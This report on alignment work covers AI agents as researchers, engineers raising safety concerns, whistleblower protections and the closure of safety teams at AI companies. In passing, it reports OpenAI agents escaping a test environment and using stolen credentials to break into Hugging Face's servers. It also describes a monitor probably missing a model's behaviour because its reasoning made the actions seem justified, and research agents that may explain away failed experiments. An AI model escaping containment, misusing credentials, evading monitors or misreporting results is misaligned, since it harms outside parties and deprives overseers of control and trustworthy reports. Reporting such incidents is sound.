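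In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is more relevant to research skills, but it relies on Anthropic's own models to rate who led a project. An outsider would want to know how often experienced researchers agreed with those ratings.

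Both companies have reasons to look advanced to investors and customers, and both chose which measurements to release. The code figures are probably the most reliable, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in a securities filing. OpenAI's 25% figure is also fairly believable because it is unflattering.

### Running experiments and choosing them

AI agents can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

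The failures were well suited to agents because each came with a way to measure success, so an agent could work like the "iterators" that safety employers wanted in 2024. Much alignment work has no such measure. For example, nobody has a reliable measure of how likely a model is to deceive people in a situation its testers haven't imagined.

Choosing what to work on seems harder for AI. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

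With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 70%. The 60% is also the best score among several models, so luck may have raised it. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The rerun gives no sign that research taste improves automatically as models get better at other things, though 92 pairs are too few to reveal a modest improvement.

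The experts' labels are also only opinions about proposals. If people agree with them just 77% of the time, the experts may be wrong about some pairs, and a model that disagreed with them could be right. A better test would be to carry out both proposals and see which produced more useful results, but that would be expensive.

The two studies are fairly consistent. When an experiment takes little time and compute and has a clear score, an agent with poor judgment can try both ideas. If each proposal needs three months and a large training run, or if nobody will know for years whether it worked, someone has to choose between them first. Over 100 such choices, a person who was right 77% of the time would pick the better project 17 more times than a model that was right 60% of the time. Skill at running standard experiments is therefore likely to lose value faster than skill at choosing good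 ones.

### Checking what the agents produce

People still need to check whether a good score reflects a real improvement. In a hypothetical example, an agent trying to reduce sycophancy could train a model to disagree with users more often. The score would improve if the test contained only users who were wrong, but the model might also contradict users who were right. A person who thought to add some correct users to the test would find the problem in minutes.

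In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic employees credited it with making major research contributions independently. The company later wrote that these claims did not hold up when people looked more closely.

Motivated reasoning would make checking even more important. AISI studied it only in cybersecurity tasks, but a research agent with the same tendency might explain away a failed experiment because the failure kept it from finishing its assignment. Its written account would then look reasonable to a reviewer who didn't examine the data. Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring. They cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified.

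People have usually learned to choose and check experiments by running many of their own, including ones that failed. If agents do most of the routine runs, and if employers hire fewer juniors as some expect, trainees will get less of this practice. An easy substitute would be for trainees to predict the result before an agent runs each experiment and record how often they are right. They could also write down which result would make them suspect a mistake, so they know what to look for when the agent reports a success.

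## Accounts of raising a safety concern at work

An engineer who finds a safety problem often needs someone else's agreement to fix it, especially if the fix would delay a launch or make the product worse in other ways. Interviews suggest that many engineers notice problems without raising them, and that people who do speak up have little power over the product. Recent dismissals and resignations at frontier laboratories give some idea of the risks of speaking up, although outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone.

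### Noticing a problem and being able to act

*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) is based on interviews by University of Manchester researchers with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. The researchers summarise the result as "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers readily recognised problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many felt unable to introduce the safeguards they wanted.

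The researchers found five obstacles:

- Each engineer works on one part of a system and may be far from the people it affects.
- Companies leave ethics to tools and checklists.
- Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over time.
- Engineers have to make ethical judgements for which they have no training.

*From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* makes an argument similar to the first point about researchers whose work ends up in military or surveillance systems. However carefully they have thought about the ethics, they are too far from where others use their work to do much to prevent it.

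Vlasceanu and colleagues used grounded theory, developing their categories from the interviews instead of testing an existing hypothesis. Every participant fitted the main category, but the researchers had built it from the same participants. Neither the paper's abstract nor the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) gives the number of interviews, which matters because agreement among eight engineers would be much weaker evidence than agreement among 80. The researchers plan a larger survey.

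They conclude that more ethics training won't fix the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the fifth obstacle, a lack of training, which more training could fix. The interviews better support the weaker claim that training isn't enough. One participant said of engineers' concerns that "none of them get raised", which might mean that engineers expect punishment or that they don't know how to raise a concern with a manager. Practice could help with the second problem.

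The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges* reports that, in a survey of more than 500 employed engineers, those with formal ethics training were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have taken action. If both figures compare all trained engineers with all untrained ones, among engineers who noticed an issue, the trained ones were only about 17% more likely to act (1.52 / 1.30 ≈ 1.17). Training may therefore help people notice problems more than it helps them act. It's also possible that people who care about ethics notice more problems and are more likely to remember their training.

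The same article describes a study that followed engineering students into work. Their concern about ethics fell at university and did not recover once they had jobs. Hardly anyone has done a study like this for AI.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues reached a conclusion close to the Manchester one in *It's about power* (2023), which drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often couldn't resolve their concerns, partly because of their employers' incentives and partly because of their own insecure circumstances. Someone whose visa depends on their job, for example, has more to lose from an argument with a manager. Widder and colleagues recommend helping engineers act together as well as identify problems.

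Engineers may also have nobody to consult. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws on earlier studies to argue that AI developers feel responsible for more than their job descriptions cover, but lack a professional community that could examine their choices. Former teachers and classmates could partly serve as one, as long as the engineer doesn't tell them anything confidential.

### How ethics workers get products changed

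People who work on AI ethics have more practice at raising concerns. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. The interviewees, who included software engineers, product managers and researchers, had little authority over products and relied heavily on informal relationships.

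The ethics workers were most persuasive when they presented a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. For example, a product team might ignore a complaint that its chatbot violates the company's fairness principle, but fix the problem if told that the chatbot gives Spanish speakers wrong answers. The ethics workers also tried to build their concerns into release procedures, documentation and reusable tools, so that they didn't have to win the same argument before every launch. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research that calls one version of this "piggybacking". An example is adding ethics questions to a privacy review that teams already have to complete.

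This approach leaves out harms that are legal and don't bother customers. The ethics workers also struggled to make a case about speculative harms, which could be a particular problem for alignment. Suppose an engineer finds signs that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. No customer has complained and no law forbids this behaviour, so the engineer can't use either of the two most persuasive arguments.

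Pushing for changes can be risky even for people hired to do it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews and observations at industry workshops, describes an "individualization of risk", in which companies announce principles but individual workers bear the consequences of pressing for them. Stanford HAI adds in a policy brief on the same study that responsible AI teams can be cut off from a company's main work. An ordinary engineer who raises a concern is in an even weaker position, because raising concerns isn't part of their job and takes time away from the work their manager assesses.

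### A note to the person who can decide

In an invented example, the online pharmacy's chatbot now handles 100,000 conversations a day. Pharmacists found 2 unsafe answers in a random sample of 500 conversations before an update, and 11 in 500 afterwards. If the update had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test).

The rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.4% to 2.2% after the update. At 100,000 conversations a day, that is about 1,800 more unsafe answers daily, with a 95% interval from roughly 400 to 3,500.

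The engineer should also mention how many comparisons the team made. If the team had tracked 20 independent measures and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about one in three.

The engineer could send the head of product a note like this:

> Unsafe medicine advice has increased since Monday's update. Could you decide by 3 pm today whether to go back to the old version? Pharmacists checked 500 random conversations from each version and found 2 unsafe answers before the update and 11 after it. At 100,000 conversations a day, that is about 400 unsafe answers a day before and 2,200 now. The true increase could be anywhere from about 400 to 3,500 a day, and it is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.02, and this was the only comparison we made). We don't know the cause yet. I recommend going back now, which takes an hour, but the decision is yours as head of product.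 By noon on Thursday I'll have pharmacists check another 1,000 conversations from the new version, so that you can decide whether to relaunch it. If you can't decide by 3 pm, I'll take this to the head of safety, as our release policy requires.

A good statistics student could write the second and third paragraphs. The rest requires knowing who at the company can reverse an update, how long that takes and where to go next. A graduate can learn this in the first week by asking, but might not think to ask until something goes wrong.

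If the current estimate is right, spending two days checking the extra 1,000 conversations before telling anyone would allow about 3,600 additional unsafe answers. If the pharmacy returned to the old version for those two days, it would lose only whatever the update improved. A researcher's instinct might still be to check first, and the case for waiting would be stronger if the old version were no longer available or had a dangerous fault of its own.

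The deadline matters because a busy manager can otherwise leave the update running without deciding to. The note also creates a record in case someone later disputes what the company knew. The engineer should keep that record on the company's systems, because a copy in a personal email account could break the rules on confidential information.

### Where to take a concern next

If the head of product refuses or doesn't reply, an employee can raise the concern in several other places. Nobody seems to have measured the drawbacks of each route for the people who use it, so the last column lists plausible ones.

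| Route | Who can act | What it may cost the person |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague or manager | A colleague can check the finding, and a manager can change the team's priorities | Time, and perhaps a reputation for being difficult |
| Launch review | Whoever approves the release | Blame for a delay |
| Risk committee | Senior staff, who may be able to stop a release or only to advise | A worse relationship with the manager they bypassed |
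| Anonymous internal channel | Legal or compliance staff, who can investigate | Less than other routes, unless the details reveal who sent the report |
| Board | Directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive | Senior managers' trust, and possibly the job |
| Regulator | Officials, who can investigate and sometimes impose fines | Legal fees, stress and possible retaliation |
| Public statement or resignation | Journalists, customers and politicians, none of whom has to do anything | Income, shares, future jobs and access to the system |

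The steps are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, but not everyone should follow them in order. Someone who sees an immediate danger might reasonably skip several.

Engineers can't tell from a committee's name how much power it has. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations that the company's leaders could reject, and a committee of the board oversaw the leaders' decisions. Before spending weeks preparing a case for a committee, an engineer would want to know whether it can stop a launch.

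Anonymity also offers less protection than it seems to. If only three people saw the pharmacists' results, a manager can make a good guess at which of them wrote an anonymous report about those results. The investigator may need to ask follow-up questions, so a channel that lets people reply without giving their names is much more useful than a suggestion box.

### Legal protection

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws don't help much with AI, because many of the risks that worry employees aren't illegal.

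California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by forbidding companies that train the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors about reports every quarter.

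SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A software engineer who came across the same danger while fixing a server might therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of the law. To count as catastrophic, a risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 would not protect the pharmacy's engineer, because the pharmacy doesn't train frontier models and its chatbot harms people one at a time.

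The European Union's protection covers more kinds of worker and company. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and can go to an authority without telling the employer first. If the employer then dismisses them, it must prove that it had another reason. The directive protects public statements only in limited cases, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the public is in imminent danger.

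The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still answer the office's questions. But the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so an engineer who reports a legal but alarming research plan might not be protected.

In August 2026, federal protection specifically for AI whistleblowers in the United States was still only a proposal, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would cover reports of legal violations and of substantial and specific dangers to the public. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

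Even with a good law, it can be hard to prove why an employer dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denies the discrimination. The burden of proof therefore matters in such disputes. Under SB 53, an employee who shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal wins unless the company provides clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

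### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A more public dispute began around the end of September 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

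OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers broke its policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). After the researchers published a letter, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no further details of what each person had done.

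The researchers give their side in social media posts and in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

- Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
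- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, the ability to check what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before he shared documents.
- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked IT to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

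All three deny leaking information to the press about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

The letter is much more specific than OpenAI's statements, but the people who wrote it have an obvious reason to defend themselves. Employers often avoid publishing details about former staff for legal or privacy reasons, so OpenAI's vagueness isn't evidence that it is lying. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have sent METR something that a policy prohibited while believing that his job required it. To settle the matter, an outsider would need the policies in force at the time, the messages the researchers sent, and some idea of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information.

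OpenAI had brought METR in itself, so this case is more useful as evidence about unclear rules than as an example of employees taking a concern outside the company against its wishes. Korbak's doctorate was on using reinforcement learning to align language models, and he later applied those techniques at Anthropic, so his research skills transferred. But a doctorate mostly rewards people for sharing what they find, and doesn't teach them what they may tell an outside auditor. Getting permission in writing would help in a job like this, although Balesni says he checked with his managers and lost his job anyway.

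Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, employees who can't tell which account is true may decide it is safer to say nothing. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but they give no figures and no longer work at the company. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is right.

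Going public did get politicians' attention. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives had sent a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models in place until there was independent oversight. Such a letter puts pressure on a company but doesn't oblige it to act.

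### Resigning in public

Resignation can be expensive even when nobody disputes the reason for it. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. The choice would have been much harder for a junior engineer with student debt and no media attention.

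Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but considered current models low-risk. People who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about whether to stay. Leaving lets someone speak more freely, but they lose access to the models and may lose the chance to improve the next test.

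Coxon's resignation went viral, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. OpenAI also pledged to slow development and paused the training of its most capable models. The resignation may have contributed, but Lau and colleagues report that companies were also disclosing new incidents of agents breaking into outside systems that month. Employees had been pressing for slower development since July through a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, according to Korbak and colleagues. A petition like this lowers the risk to each employee, since a company can't easily dismiss 394 people.

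By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Both statements are too general to check.

Public cases like these probably make escalation look more dangerous and less effective than it usually is. If the pharmacy's head of product goes back to the old version by 3 pm, no journalist will write about it. Companies could give a fairer picture by publishing how many safety concerns employees raised each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later.

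## Case reports of safety and ethics teams being closed or moved

Specialist safety and ethics teams let people with alignment or ethics training use it at work, and they give other engineers somewhere to take concerns. Since 2020, several large companies have closed, split up or moved such teams. Many of the staff stayed at the same company, but nobody seems to have tracked whether they still had the time and authority to use their skills. The evidence is mostly journalism and company statements.

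### Google, Twitter and Meta, 2020–2023

Google's Ethical AI group lost several leaders after the company dismissed the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* links the dismissal to a paper in which Gebru criticised large language models. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) links it to criticism of Google's record on diversity, an account that Google disputed. Neither article reports that Google closed the group. But losing senior people can make a group much less effective, because they train junior staff and often have the contacts needed to get a product changed.

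Twitter cut its ethical AI team in November 2022, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive. The team studied political bias, among other things. According to Bove, its members knew Musk planned to eliminate it, so they rushed to publish months of research in the weeks before he took over. Other companies could still use the findings, but Twitter had lost the people who knew how to apply them to its own software. By then, Twitter also had no active press office to explain the decision.

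Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, in September 2022. The company told Fortune that most of them were still at Meta and now worked directly with product teams. That year it also decentralised its separate Responsible AI unit so that staff would work more closely with product designers. In 2023, Meta reportedly broke up what remained of that unit and moved most of its people to teams building generative AI products.

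### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

The closure at Microsoft is much better documented, because Platformer spoke to current and former employees and obtained a recording of a meeting. The Ethics and Society team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them to other parts of the company, leaving about seven on the team. It eliminated the team in March 2023, as part of layoffs of 10,000 employees.

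The team's main skill was turning general principles into rules that a product team could apply. A separate Office of Responsible AI, which continued after the layoffs, wrote the principles. One former employee recalled that people would read them and say, "I don't know how this applies." The Ethics and Society team showed them how the principles applied, and wrote rules where there were none. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine how a product might hurt people.

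The team's work on Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions, is a good example:

1. Team members tested the product. When they typed only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, the results were almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work.
2. They worked out who could be hurt. Artists could lose income, and their complaints could damage Microsoft's reputation.
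3. They proposed specific changes. Microsoft could block prompts that named living artists, and it could create a marketplace that sold an artist's work when someone searched for their name.

A developer who had read only that AI should be fair would probably not think of either proposal. Before anyone can program even the first one, someone has to decide where the list of living artists comes from, what to do about an artist who shares a name with a politician, whether misspelt names count, and whether artists can choose to allow the prompts. These decisions require some knowledge of copyright, how people write prompts, and how filters work. Few people learn all three in one degree, which is a good reason to put philosophers, designers and engineers in the same team.

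The team argued partly that the tool could damage Microsoft's brand, the kind of argument that ethics workers at other companies have found persuasive. It is unclear how well this worked. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal and launched the tool in test countries anyway. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made some other change. Someone with access to both versions could have tried the same artists' names in each to see whether the change solved the problem.

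Microsoft gave more than one explanation for breaking up the team. John Montgomery, a vice president, told staff in October 2022 that the company's leaders wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed", and that much of the team would move because of this pressure. When employees asked him to reconsider, he refused, but said the team was "evolving" and product teams would take over more of its work. After the closure, a spokesperson told Fortune Microsoft had "hundreds" of employees working on AI ethics.

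Montgomery's remarks give some support to the former staff's view that they had lost an argument about priorities. He presented speed as the reason for the move, and talked about spreading the work among product teams only when questioned. Specialists who joined those teams would have faced the same pressure to launch quickly.

Microsoft still did some central safety work through its AI red team. But a red team mostly looks for weaknesses in existing systems, while the Ethics and Society team tried to influence what the company built. A graduate with a background in design or philosophy would probably find it easier to use that training on a team like Ethics and Society.

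### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff at least five times since 2024. The first reorganisation ended Superalignment, a team that worked on long-term risks from AI. According to Trends MENA's *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks*, the company began dissolving the team in the spring of 2024 and moved its members to other projects and research. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*.

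Safety staff who are moved to other teams may still leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, said in an interview published that August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people, remained at the company (Fortune, 2024). He thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". These figures are one former employee's estimate and depend on whose work counts as AGI safety, but companies rarely publish even a rough count of how many safety staff remain several months after a reorganisation.

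In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that advised the company on its own and the world's readiness for artificial general intelligence. CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* reported the closure and the resignation of the team's leader, Miles Brundage. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage said that OpenAI's new chief economist would take over part of the work, but he did not specify where the other staff would go. The same article connects his departure with difficulties over research he wanted to publish. Gebru's dismissal also followed a dispute involving a paper, according to Platformer, and a company can limit what its researchers publish without closing a team.

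The next closure came in February 2026. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describes a group devoted to "safe" and "trustworthy" development. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the company reassigned the other members. Gizmodo suggests that Mission Alignment was the successor to Superalignment, but OpenAI also had a separate Alignment team, which had advertised for people to develop ways to make AI reliably follow human intentions. A headline about an alignment team closing can therefore mislead readers into thinking that the company has stopped doing alignment research.

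In July 2026, OpenAI combined the management of its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by Wired reporter Zeff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Chen said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

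There are good reasons to involve safety staff earlier. Company red teamers interviewed in China complained that they often tested products too late to change much. Glaese also had relevant safety expertise. The drawback is that one person became responsible for both research progress and the work that might slow it down. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company still had a head of preparedness, whose job was to prepare for severe risks.

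In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. Only weeks before the reported closure, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Several other outlets repeated the story before OpenAI denied it. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes an apology for the inaccurate information. Constantin (2026) added the denial to her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

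The two sides disagree more about what to call the change than about what happened. Nobody disputes that different senior staff are responsible for different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. One could reasonably call this either a team without a separate head or several smaller teams with the same boss.

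The difference matters most for risks that involve more than one specialty. Suppose an AI agent could steal passwords from a laboratory and use them to order dangerous biological material. The cybersecurity specialists might judge the theft to be minor, and the biology specialists might assume that nobody could get past the laboratory's security. Someone has to combine the two assessments. Jain could do this, but she has other responsibilities, whereas it would have been a main task for a head of preparedness.

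OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI had also described it as streamlining before the company goes public. Streamlining is a different aim from integration, and it would be a worrying reason to reorganise a team that had just become more necessary.

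### Google moves a team away from its developers

In early September 2026, Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, which develops its models, to global affairs, which handles public policy and lobbying. The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*.

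DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports concern inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access. These predictions predate the move, so they aren't evidence that the team's work got worse.

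Google can't defend this transfer with Microsoft's argument about integration, because the transfer put more distance between the specialists and the people who build the models. It could argue that a team outside DeepMind is freer to criticise DeepMind's developers, which is true, but the team would depend on managers whose job includes making Google look good to governments. Whether the team can still test a model properly will depend on practical arrangements, such as how early it gets access, how much computing power it has and whether developers have to answer its questions.

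### Specialists in product teams or a team of their own

The companies argue that specialists who move into product teams can influence a design before it becomes expensive to change, get to know the product, and teach colleagues who watch them work. Research on transfer supports part of this argument, because people use new skills more when their colleagues support them. Stanford researchers who interviewed ethics workers also found that a separate team can lose touch with a company's main work.

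Former staff argue that a product team can easily ignore a specialist who works for it. The manager who decides the specialist's pay and promotion may have targets that depend on the product launching on time. A central team can say no with less risk to its members' careers. It can also notice when several products have the same problem, and it gives junior staff experienced people to learn from.

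Embedding specialists in product teams spreads their skill through the whole company only if the company hires many more of them or they have time to train their colleagues. Suppose a company has 100 product teams and a central team of 30 ethics specialists. If it moves 23 of the specialists to separate product teams, those teams get much more help, but the other 77 have to share the remaining seven specialists. If the company then closes the central team, those 77 teams have no specialists to help them.

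Companies can have a central group that maintains the tests and has the power to delay a launch, as well as specialists in product teams who do most of the daily work. Microsoft kept people who wrote principles and people who worked on products, but former employees objected that it had removed the people who connected the two.

### How to tell whether the skill has spread

An outsider could distinguish these two readings with fairly simple records from before a reorganisation and a year after it.

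| What to record | If the skill has spread | If the company has lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent on safety or ethics | It stays the same or rises | It falls as specialists take on other tasks |
| Changes to products | Teams fix more problems before launch | Specialists report similar problems, but teams fix fewer |
| Authority to delay | A specialist can hold a launch until a senior person decides | A product manager can overrule the specialist without telling anyone |
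| Work by non-specialists | Colleagues can build a good test themselves | Testing stops when the specialist leaves |

Headcount can be misleading if people spend only part of their time on the work. If 300 employees each spend 5% of their time on AI ethics, they do as much work as 15 full-time staff, which is half the size of Microsoft's team at its peak. Microsoft's "hundreds" might spend much more than 5% of their time on it, but the company didn't say how much in its statement to Fortune.

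The number of launch delays is also hard to interpret alone. A company might have fewer delays because its teams solve problems earlier or because nobody dares to ask for one. Counting the serious problems that customers find after launch would help. If both numbers fall while use of the products stays about the same, earlier fixes become the more likely explanation.

A company could learn more by moving its specialists to product teams in stages and choosing at random which teams receive one first. It could then compare those teams with the ones still waiting. This would show whether an embedded specialist helps more than access to a central team does, but not what would happen after the central team closed.

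None of the companies' explanations includes figures like these. OpenAI's promise to involve safety staff earlier would be among the easiest to check. The company could publish how many weeks before each launch safety staff first received the model, how often they asked for a delay and how often they got one.

### What gets into the news

News reports make safety teams look more fragile than they are, because a closure is more newsworthy than a new hire. Suppose companies opened 50 safety teams over five years and closed 20. If journalists reported 80% of the closures but only 10% of the openings, readers would see 16 stories about closures and five about openings, even though there were 30 more teams than before. Nobody seems to have a complete list of teams to check the reports against, and Donig's figures on ethics jobs can't replace one because they are shares, not counts.

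Several articles can also come from a single source. Engadget, Constantin and CTech all based their stories about Preparedness on the Financial Times, so together they are hardly stronger evidence than the original report. Bove's article on the cuts of 2022 and 2023 also starts from a Financial Times report. It says that Google had cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs and that Amazon had laid off an ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live streaming service. Google replied that the claims about it were inaccurate and that it was still investing in these teams. Neither side gave numbers, so it is hard to know who was right.

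Both former staff and companies have reasons to exaggerate. People who lost a job they believed in are likely to think the team was essential, and those content with a transfer have little reason to call a journalist. A company that wants to attract investors or avoid regulation will prefer to describe a cut as integration. Montgomery's remarks about speed are more believable than most of these accounts, because he made them in an internal meeting and they don't make Microsoft look good.

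### The commitment to form internal teams

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will also announce how they plan to check that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

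These dates implement an accord the companies signed in September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord calls for giving oversight staff enough power to do their jobs, which is close to what former staff say they lacked. But the White House did not announce a way to enforce it, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the December deadline is for hiring an auditor and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

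Google, Meta and OpenAI have all closed or moved safety or ethics teams, so the promise could mark a real change. But it could also change very little, because the White House statement sets no minimum size or budget for the teams, and a company that already employs safety staff could meet the deadline by putting some of them under a new team name.

The audits may create more new work for people with alignment training, because they require someone who can build evaluations, check model judges and explain the results to a board. Auditors don't rely on a product manager for promotion, but the company still pays them and controls their access to its models. The standards due in January will be more informative than the announcement of the teams, especially if they specify who can delay a launch and what happens when a product manager disagrees.
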